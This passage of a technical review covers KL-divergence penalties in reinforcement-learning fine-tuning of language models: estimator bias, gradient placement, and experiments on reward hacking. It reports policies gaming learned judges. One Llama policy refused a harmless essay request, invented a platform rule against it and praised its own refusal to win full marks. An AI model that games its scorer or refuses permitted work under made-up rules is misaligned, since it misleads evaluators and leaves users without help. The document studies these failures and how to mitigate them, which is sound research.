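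Computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at a single position requires storing both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) instead sum exactly over the 32 or so most likely tokens and use one sampled token to estimate the rest. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Average accuracy was 34.8% with K3, 36.4% with their estimate of the reverse KL and 42.3% with their estimate of the forward KL. Adding a small term that raises entropy increased accuracy with the reverse KL to 42.5%, so the direction of the divergence may matter less here than how much entropy the policy keeps.

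### The two terms of the gradient

Let $k(y)$ be any of these estimates. Its average depends on the model's weights in two ways, because $\pi$ appears in the formula and $\pi$ also determines which responses the program samples. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k(y)]}_{\text{path-wise term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]}_{\text{score-function term}}$$

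*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that many open-source projects compute only one of the two. Which one they compute depends on where the developer puts the estimate.

When the estimate goes in the reward, as in PPO, the program treats it as a constant and subtracts β times its value from the reward. The usual update then multiplies the result by $\nabla \log \pi$, which produces only the score-function term. When the estimate goes in the loss, as in GRPO, the program adds β times the estimate to the loss and uses automatic differentiation. This accounts for how the weights change the estimate for the sampled token, but not for how they change the probability of sampling that token, so it produces only the path-wise term.

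For K1, the path-wise term is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. K1 in the reward therefore gives the entire correct gradient, while K1 in the loss gives only random noise that averages to zero. Liu and colleagues add that the reference policy doesn't appear in the gradient of K1 in the loss, since $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not depend on the weights being trained.

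### One case worked through

Take the same policy and reference, and differentiate by the first token's logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. Raising this logit increases the first token's log probability at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the second token's at a rate of 0.8. The true gradient of the reverse KL is then

$$0.8 \times 0.470 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.916) \times (-0.8) = 0.075 + 0.147 = 0.222$$

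It is positive, so minimising the penalty lowers the logit and brings the policy back toward (0.5, 0.5). The same calculation for each formula and placement gives:

| Formula | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| K2 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| K3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

K2 has the right gradient when used in the loss, even though its average is wrong. K3 has the right average, but its gradient is wrong in both the reward and the loss. In the loss, K3 multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ by $1 - u$, which is 0.375 for the first token and −1.5 for the second. The resulting gradient is 0.300, which is exactly the gradient of the forward KL.

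Putting K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. K3 penalises each sampled token, and with two tokens and an even reference, the penalty is larger on the token the policy already samples too rarely. The update makes that token rarer still, which increases its penalty and moves the policy further from the reference. This happens from any starting policy other than (0.5, 0.5). With an uneven reference, the push can go either way. For example, if the reference is (0.99, 0.01) and the policy has moved to (0.5, 0.5), K3 in the reward pushes the policy back toward the reference.

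The two K3 entries add up to 0.222, as expected from the product rule. A developer can therefore recover the true gradient by putting K3 in both the reward and the loss.

### What K3 in the loss restrains

Tang and Munos have a neat argument that the restraint from K3 in the loss is an accident. Multiply the added part, $u - 1$, by any constant λ. The estimate still has the right average, because the added part averages to zero. But its gradient in the loss is λ times the forward-KL gradient, so a developer could double the penalty or remove it just by changing a constant that is supposed to affect only noise. They call the practice a bug. (They also use "reverse" for the divergence that most researchers call forward.)

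They checked this on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. When they minimised the divergence alone, it grew with K1 in the loss, probably because noise made the weights drift randomly. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, K3 in the loss converged to the optimum of the forward-KL penalty rather than to $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Even in this simplest setting, the exponential formula from the previous section does not describe the optimum under GRPO's usual penalty.

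K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss have similar effects near the reference, where $-\log u$ and $1 - u$ are almost equal, but they diverge as the policy moves away. If the policy has raised a token's probability from one in a million to 0.5, K1 in the reward multiplies that token's gradient by about 13. K3 in the loss multiplies it by just under 1, and this factor stays below 1 however far the probability rises. If the policy has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the K1 factor is about −6 and the K3 factor is −499. The policy rarely samples such a token, but when it does, the update can be very large. Liu and colleagues describe K3 in the loss as only a first-order approximation, which constrains the policy too weakly when probabilities rise and can make updates unstable when they fall.

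Their experiment compared K2 with K3 in the loss by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO on about 7,300 problems, at a high β of 0.5. K2 kept the policy closer to the reference, which is consistent with K3 being the looser constraint. K2 also gave steadier rewards and slightly higher entropy. Both penalties lowered the reward compared with a run without one.

Tang and Munos found hardly any difference between the correct gradient and K3 in the loss when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Both methods gave similar curves of reward against KL from the reference. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two divergences to be nearly equal. The difference was large when they used the KL alone to train the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one, where the two models start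 far apart. K3 in the loss then barely reduced the reverse KL.

### The cost of later tokens

A response has many tokens, and each one changes the context for all the tokens after it. The true gradient for a whole response takes this into account. It multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ for the token at position $t$ by

$$\sum_{s \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}$$

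A penalty in the loss usually works on one token at a time and includes only the part with $s = t$.

Suppose a response can open in two ways, and the policy and the reference give the same probability to each. The two models continue identically after the first opening, but their continuations differ by 5 nats after the second. Choosing the second opening more often raises the KL of the whole response, so the full gradient discourages it. A token-by-token loss has no effect on the choice of opening, because the models agree at that position.

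Liu and colleagues prove that K2 in the loss is equivalent to K1 in the reward by treating an entire response as a single action. The equivalence fails if the program applies K2 to each token separately, as most programs with loss penalties do, because each token's gradient then omits the penalties on later tokens. K3 in the loss follows the forward-KL gradient at each position, but in contexts written by the trained policy, whereas the forward KL of a whole response uses contexts written by the reference. Its gradient is therefore not that of the forward or the reverse KL of the whole response.

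It is unclear whether the missing part matters in practice. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including it reduced the KL faster. Zhang and Ba concede that the full gradient is correct for the stated objective, but they advise against it for reasoning models, whose responses are long and whose rewards are reliable. In their search experiments, WARP, an older method with a whole-response penalty, reached 10.6% average accuracy, while GRPO with a per-token penalty reached 31.2%. This compares two complete methods, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty type alone.

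*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature more directly by subtracting from GRPO's advantage β times the sum of the KL term over the current and later tokens. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reached a pass@16 of 64% with this change, 51% with the ordinary loss penalty and 53% with no penalty. On the same problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 41% with the change and 47% with the ordinary penalty. The benefit seems to depend on the model, or perhaps on tuning.

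### Training the same models with each version

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They first measured gradient errors in a toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, where the exact gradient has a formula. K1 in the reward had very little bias, and K3 in the reward had the most. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, using samples from the current policy. They put K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss and tested β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

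K3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse in accuracy at every β for both models, which is consistent with the wrong sign in the worked case. K1 in the loss was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, it was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption conflict on whether it was stable at 0.1. In the stable runs, Qwen performed about as well as a model trained without a penalty, as expected in theory for a term that adds only noise to the gradient. Liu and colleagues' run with K1 in the loss at β = 0.5 was also almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. The noise does not systematically move the policy in any direction, but it grows with β, and whether it destabilises training evidently varies with the model and the set-up.

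K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave the more accurate models. Shah and colleagues tested on two sets of mathematics problems (in domain) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions (out of domain). The average relative gains of K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss were:

| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
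| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are percentages of the lower score, not percentage points. The advantage appears in both models, but one gains more out of domain and the other more in domain, so the results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects.

A further run on Qwen at β = 0.1 tested the prediction that K3 works when it is in both the reward and the loss. Three setups had the correct gradient: K1 in the reward, K1 in both and K3 in both. They performed similarly, and all beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both did best on the science questions. This is good evidence that the gradient, rather than the formula itself, explains the difference.

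Shah and colleagues' comparison does not show which property of the gradient is responsible for the gap in accuracy. Moving from K3 in the loss to any of the correct versions changes the direction of the KL and makes the gradient include each token's effect on the KL at later tokens. It may also change the strength of the penalty. Accuracy fell as β rose, so a version that restrained the policy less at the same β would score higher for that reason alone. Their measurements are compatible with this, since the models trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL and those trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy. However, Shah and colleagues say that these measurements don't explain the gap. Comparing runs that reach the same KL, as Tang and Munos did, would be a fairer test than comparing runs with the same β.

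They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance, and the run with no penalty did best.

Putting K1 in the reward is unsafe with some algorithms. Yao and colleagues used it with GRPO on three Qwen3 models, and all three collapsed, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four answers to a question are right, with log ratios of 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalised rewards are 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages would be the same at β = 1. On any such question, β has no effect and the penalty is as strong as a full reward signal. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem because their algorithms subtract a baseline and do not divide by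 the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues avoid it by adding the penalty after the division.

### Samples from an older policy

The calculations so far assume that the current policy generated the samples, but often an older one did. PPO and GRPO may split a batch into several updates, so after the first update the remaining samples come from a slightly older policy. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses while others update the weights, so the samples can come from a policy many updates old.

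Importance sampling, the standard correction for samples drawn from an older policy, multiplies each sample's estimate by the ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which also appears in PPO's clipped objective. Suppose the older policy was (0.5, 0.5), the current one is (0.8, 0.2), and the reference is still (0.5, 0.5). Without the correction, K1 averages −0.223, although a KL divergence can't be negative. Weighting the two tokens by their ratios, 1.6 and 0.4, gives the correct value of 0.193.

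A penalty in the reward usually gets this correction automatically, because PPO multiplies the whole advantage by ρ, but a penalty in the loss doesn't. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that GRPO's K3 term lacks the ratio ρ. In the example, the uncorrected gradient of K3 in the loss is 0.64, compared with 0.300 with fresh samples.

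Their remedy is to multiply K3 by ρ and differentiate the product. The value of ρ corrects for the age of the samples, and its derivative supplies the missing score-function term, so the gradient becomes 0.222, the true reverse-KL value. If the program treats ρ as a constant, it corrects only for the age of the samples, and the gradient is 0.300. Zhang and Ba separate the two effects. Even with fresh samples, where ρ equals 1, they multiply K3 by a ratio whose value is 1 but whose derivative is nonzero, which alone changes the penalty from forward to reverse KL.

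Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems over DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO. Their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the corrected penalty.

Correcting an entire response is harder because the exact weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a few such responses would dominate the batch. Programs therefore use a separate ratio for each token, which leaves some bias. Yao and colleagues stress that the ratios can't restore the penalty on later tokens if the loss left it out.

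Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters in asynchronous runs, where none of the four versions has an exactly correct gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used a β of only 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where higher levels allow older samples. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again gave better final scores than K3 in the loss on every test.

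In these experiments, the penalty mostly reduced accuracy when the samples were fresh, but a very small penalty prevented failure when they were old. It did so despite the bias from using K3 in the loss, so an approximate pull toward the reference seems to be enough if the only goal is stability.

### The same β can mean different penalties

The simplest case has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0. For this case, we can calculate the policy that training converges to under each version of the penalty. The table gives the probability of the rewarded response, and the last column gives the β at which K1 in the reward would produce the same probability as K3 in the loss.

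| Stated β | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 100% | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 91% | 100% | 0.43 |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 98% | 100% | 0.26 |

At β = 0.04, K3 in the loss restrains this policy as much as K1 in the reward would at a β more than six times as large. This ratio is not fixed, and K3 in the loss can also restrain a policy less than K1 in the reward does at the same β, as it did at β = 0.2 for the question that the reference gets right 1% of the time.

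When K1 is in the reward, the penalty on an early token includes the log ratios of all later tokens, so its size depends on the length of the response. According to Liu and colleagues, PPO implementations typically normalise the penalty together with the reward, whereas GRPO does not. The size of the penalty also changes when samples come from an earlier version of the policy and the penalty isn't corrected for this.

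Studies that report the same β may therefore have applied penalties of different strengths and in different directions. A study that put K1 in the loss applied no penalty on average, whatever β it reports, so its results should be grouped with those of runs at β = 0. To compare two experiments, a reader needs to know the formula, where it was applied, how it was normalised and how old samples were treated. Preferably, the reader should also know the KL that each run reached.

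## Theorems and experiments on reward hacking

One of the original reasons for the penalty in RLHF was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are still informative. This argument depends on the penalty both limiting how far the policy moves in total and steering that movement toward real improvements rather than the reward model's mistakes. The penalty does limit total movement if β is large enough and the program uses the right gradient, but the evidence that it steers the movement is much weaker.

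### The KL cost of a hack

The KL penalty depends only on how much more or less likely a response has become, not on its quality. If the reference model shows a behaviour with probability $p$, a policy that always shows it has a minimum KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the reference, as with the correct answers in the theory section. For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, this minimum is 6.9 nats, whether the behaviour is checking the arithmetic or flattering the judge.

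Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case. Good responses have a true reward of 0 and the judge scores them correctly. Bad responses have a true reward of −1, but the judge overrates them and gives them a small positive score. Suppose the reference gives a bad response once in a thousand times and the judge scores it 0.5. On the reference's own samples the judge's mean squared error is only 0.00225, so a check on ordinary outputs would find almost nothing wrong. The exact optimum of the penalised objective is then:

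| β | Bad responses | Average true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 13% | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 96% | −0.96 | 6.4 |
| 0.04 | 99.6% | −0.996 | 6.9 |

Over a 1,000-token response, 6.9 nats is less than 0.01 nats per token, a drift that would not cause alarm. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose asking humans to label the kind of response an optimised policy would produce, because labels on the reference policy's typical responses rarely cover bad responses.

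The penalty selects against a hack when the reference model produces it less often than an honest method that earns the same reward. Suppose the honest method has a reference probability of one in a thousand and the hack one in a million. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the honest method a thousand times as likely as the hack at every β. If the scorer wrongly gives the hack 0.5 more reward, the two become equally likely at β = 0.5/ln 1000, or about 0.072, and the hack is more likely at smaller values. The penalty therefore gives some protection against exploits that the reference model would almost never produce, but none against those it already produces more often than honest successes.

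### Heavy-tailed errors

In these examples the scorer's error is bounded. If the error can be extremely large, a policy can exploit it with almost no increase in KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They consider heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

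"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the measured reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any KL limit $ε > 0$, some policy has an average measured reward above $M$ and a KL below $ε$. The theorem requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF, but doesn't require the error in the measured reward to be independent of the true value. If the true value is light-tailed, its average can rise only slightly at such a small KL, so the policy can have a very high measured reward while being little or no better than the reference.

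The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of rewards above it to roughly $c/t$, for some constant $c$. For a numerical example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1. The average error among those responses is then $1.5t$. Let a policy give them with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. Its average error rises by about 15, whatever the threshold:

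| Threshold $t$ | Reference's chance of exceeding it | Policy's chance | Gain in measured reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the errors are independent of the true value, the gain in true value is zero in every row. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the measured gain arbitrarily large, and the KL still shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises.

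When the reward has a heavy upper tail, the optimum from the theory section doesn't exist for any β. Its normalising constant $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, and that average is infinite.

However, the theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. The policy in the third row relies on responses that the reference gives once in a trillion samples, so a training run that samples from the policy would almost certainly never produce one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. A checker that returns 0 or 1 is therefore safe from this failure, though not from the one in the previous table.

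### Light tails, and why they are not enough

When errors have light tails, a small KL guarantees a small gain from them. If the errors in the example followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy 0.15 nats from the reference could gain at most 0.55 from them. A gain of 15 would need at least 112 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also state that when the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimum's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion, but a direct argument works for normal distributions. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, and under independence this factor acts on $V$ and $X$ separately. If both have a standard deviation of 1, each average rises by 1/β. At β = 0.5 the measured reward rises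 by 4, of which 2 is real. Independent, light-tailed errors therefore waste part of the optimisation but never reverse its benefit. True value rises here as the penalty gets weaker, although the theorem is sometimes taken as a defence of the penalty.

Independence is the weak assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails and errors that average zero at every level of true value. True value follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the scorer judges all others perfectly. A true value of 6 turns up about once in a billion responses, while an error above 6 turns up about once in 740 of the middling ones. Nearly all top scores therefore go to middling responses. However hard one selects for a high score, the average true value never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit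 as 0, but within the middling group selection still favours the upper end.)

The same researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts sampled from a Llama chat model, but its results on random token strings were ambiguous. The researchers also used the reward model's gradients to search for adversarial strings. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model, while average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence that heavy tails are not the usual problem in RLHF today. It also makes dependence between errors and true value the likelier explanation for observed failures, as the researchers say.

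### Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence

KL regularisation is weak in the heavy-tailed case because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that has become a million times likelier contributes a value of only 13.8 to the average. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] - 1$, averages the ratio itself, so the same response contributes a million. In the table of thresholds, the policy at $t$ = 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the policy at $t$ = 1,000,000 has one of about 100 million. Exploiting responses further into the tail therefore increases the chi-squared divergence, whereas it reduces the KL divergence. The gain in measured reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so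 limiting this divergence fails to limit the gain only if that standard deviation is infinite.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the two penalties in five environments and reports that chi-squared often does better, including against reward hacking in RLHF. But a rare honest solution also has a high ratio, so the chi-squared penalty penalises novelty more heavily without distinguishing honest solutions from exploits.

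### What happened when researchers measured true reward

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of a training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large reward model. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled about 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and a policy trained on a proxy's score while the researchers tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

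$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their peaks came later and were higher.

If the proxy's errors were independent noise with light tails, as in the light-tailed example, some of the optimisation would be wasted but the gold score would keep rising. Because the gold score falls in this curve, the errors must be related to what makes a response good or bad, or have heavier tails than the simple model assumes.

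Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done. At a given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score, so the extra proxy reward came from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it on only one size of policy. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

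"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions against using KL to measure how much optimisation has occurred. Picking the best of $n$ samples has a KL of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for $n$ = 1,000, while reinforcement learning needs far more KL for a similar gain. Some changes to the policy increase the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

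How much drift is useful depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in an idealised model that $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2M)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the reference's responses. (The full bound has a further factor for how many responses are relevant to each prompt.) With 600 comparisons, KL beyond about 7 nats brings no guaranteed further benefit, and with 300,000 comparisons the figure is about 13. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 37%.

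Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold reward with an R² of at least 0.95 in nearly every setting, though $\log M$ itself fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the budgets don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. The results still imply that no single β or KL target suits every reward model.

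### Sweeping β

More recent sweeps agree with much of this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter model that writes summaries. Higher values kept the policy at lower KL but also limited useful exploration. The paper's method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward than any of the penalised runs, at a moderate KL. The paper attributes the difference to its method controlling the directions in which the policy moves, while the penalty controls how far it moves.

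Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, also target the direction in which training changes the policy. During training, a language model reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for specific bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could run for longer and ended with better results.

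Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against a range of language-model judges. These were Qwen3 models trained to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some wrote out their reasoning before scoring and others scored immediately. Every policy trained on a judge without reasoning eventually hacked it, getting near-perfect scores from that judge and poor ones from the gold judge, and using a larger judge only delayed this.

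The β sweep used the largest non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Runs at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all showed reward hacking similar to the run at β = 0. The sweep covers only one judge and one policy. Its KL penalty is also a term in GRPO's loss, so these values of β may restrain the policy less than they would in PPO, where the penalty is part of the reward. A much larger β would presumably have prevented the hacking by preventing most of the learning.

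They didn't repeat the sweep with the reasoning judges. Policies trained on those judges also scored very well with the gold judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the Llama policy had learned a trick. When asked for a short essay on good habits, it refused, invented a platform rule against such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this full marks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing and ranked above Gemini 2.5. In any experiment with a gold model, including those of Gao and colleagues, a rising gold score shows real improvement only if the policy hasn't found something that fools the gold model as well.

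### Reference resets

A test of reference resets shows that two procedures with the same penalised optimum can give policies of different quality, so the optimum alone doesn't determine the result. In a reset, the program replaces the reference with the current policy and continues training with the penalty measured from the new reference. If each of $k$ rounds at strength β reaches its optimum, they end at the same policy as a single run at β/k with the original reference, as with the repeated exact updates in the theory section.

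Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the standard. The figures are the share of test posts for which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | After SFT | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
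|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β in the range tested matched the resets. Since lowering β should reach the same optimum, the resets' advantage must come from the path that training takes.

They explain this by the sharpness of the solution, meaning how much the reward drops when the weights change slightly. Just after a reset, the gradient is large and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, continued training moves the policy to a flatter region, where the reward model predicts the gold model's preferences more accurately. The next round then starts with a more reliable reward. They therefore reset after a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the reward levels off.

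The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Training with resets took many more gradient steps, so some of the benefit could come from longer training. The equivalence also holds only for the true reverse-KL penalty. With K3 in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, the optima differ slightly. For example, if two responses start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0, two rounds at β = 1 give the rewarded response a probability of 84%, while one run at β = 0.5 gives it 81%. That gap seems too small to account for 16 percentage points.

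### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the KL penalty and rewarded flatness directly. Their method maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average measured reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a little way along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set-up, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

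In the supporting theory, penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where the policy is less likely to give two similar responses with very different measured rewards. If the true reward varies smoothly between similar responses, fewer such pairs means fewer mistakes by the reward model. The proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and neither assumption holds for a language model. The proof also does not cover a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region, where the method could even encourage hacking.

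They compared the methods on general instructions (AlpacaFarm) and on school mathematics (GSM8K), using Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are true accuracies on test problems:

| Task and source of reward | Model | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
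| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. With a learned scorer, the KL penalty did better than no regularisation every time, and in one case it prevented a near-total collapse. This conflicts with the sweep by Liu, Yu and colleagues. It also fits poorly with the idea that the penalty merely stops a run early, because the AlpacaFarm runs without a penalty also used early stopping.

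Several differences could explain the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each model by a grid search, which gave the penalised method several attempts, while the unregularised method had no strength to tune. Their AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, with early stopping, while Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200. The kind of hack probably matters as well. On GSM8K, the unregularised policy exploited the judge with masses of brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty should work best against this kind of exploit, because a reference model hardly ever writes such text.

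With the rule-based checker, the penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. Something like reward hacking occurred there too, because the reward combined correctness with formatting and the unregularised policy concentrated on formatting, which was easier.

### When the penalty preserves the hacks

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a case where the KL penalty increased hacking. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. The setup was small enough to compute every probability, and the KL, exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The hack fraction is the probability of the accepted wrong answer divided by the total probability of the two accepted answers, averaged over problems.

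At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, this fraction can't change, because equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. The base model's fraction was 0.128, so accuracy at the optimum would stay below about 0.87 at any β.

Training without a KL penalty did better than the optimum. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the hack fraction fell by 0.104 and accuracy reached 0.978. One reason is that ordinary gradient updates favour whichever accepted answer is already more likely, which was usually the right one. Another is that the model uses the same weights for every problem. A wrong string that earned a reward on one problem earned none on the other 63, and the updates from those 63 made it less likely on every problem.

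Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this effect, returning the hack fraction to the base model's level and lowering accuracy to 0.821. About two thirds of the lost accuracy corresponds to the return of the hacks. The rest is presumably wrong answers that the checker rejects but that remain under a strong penalty.

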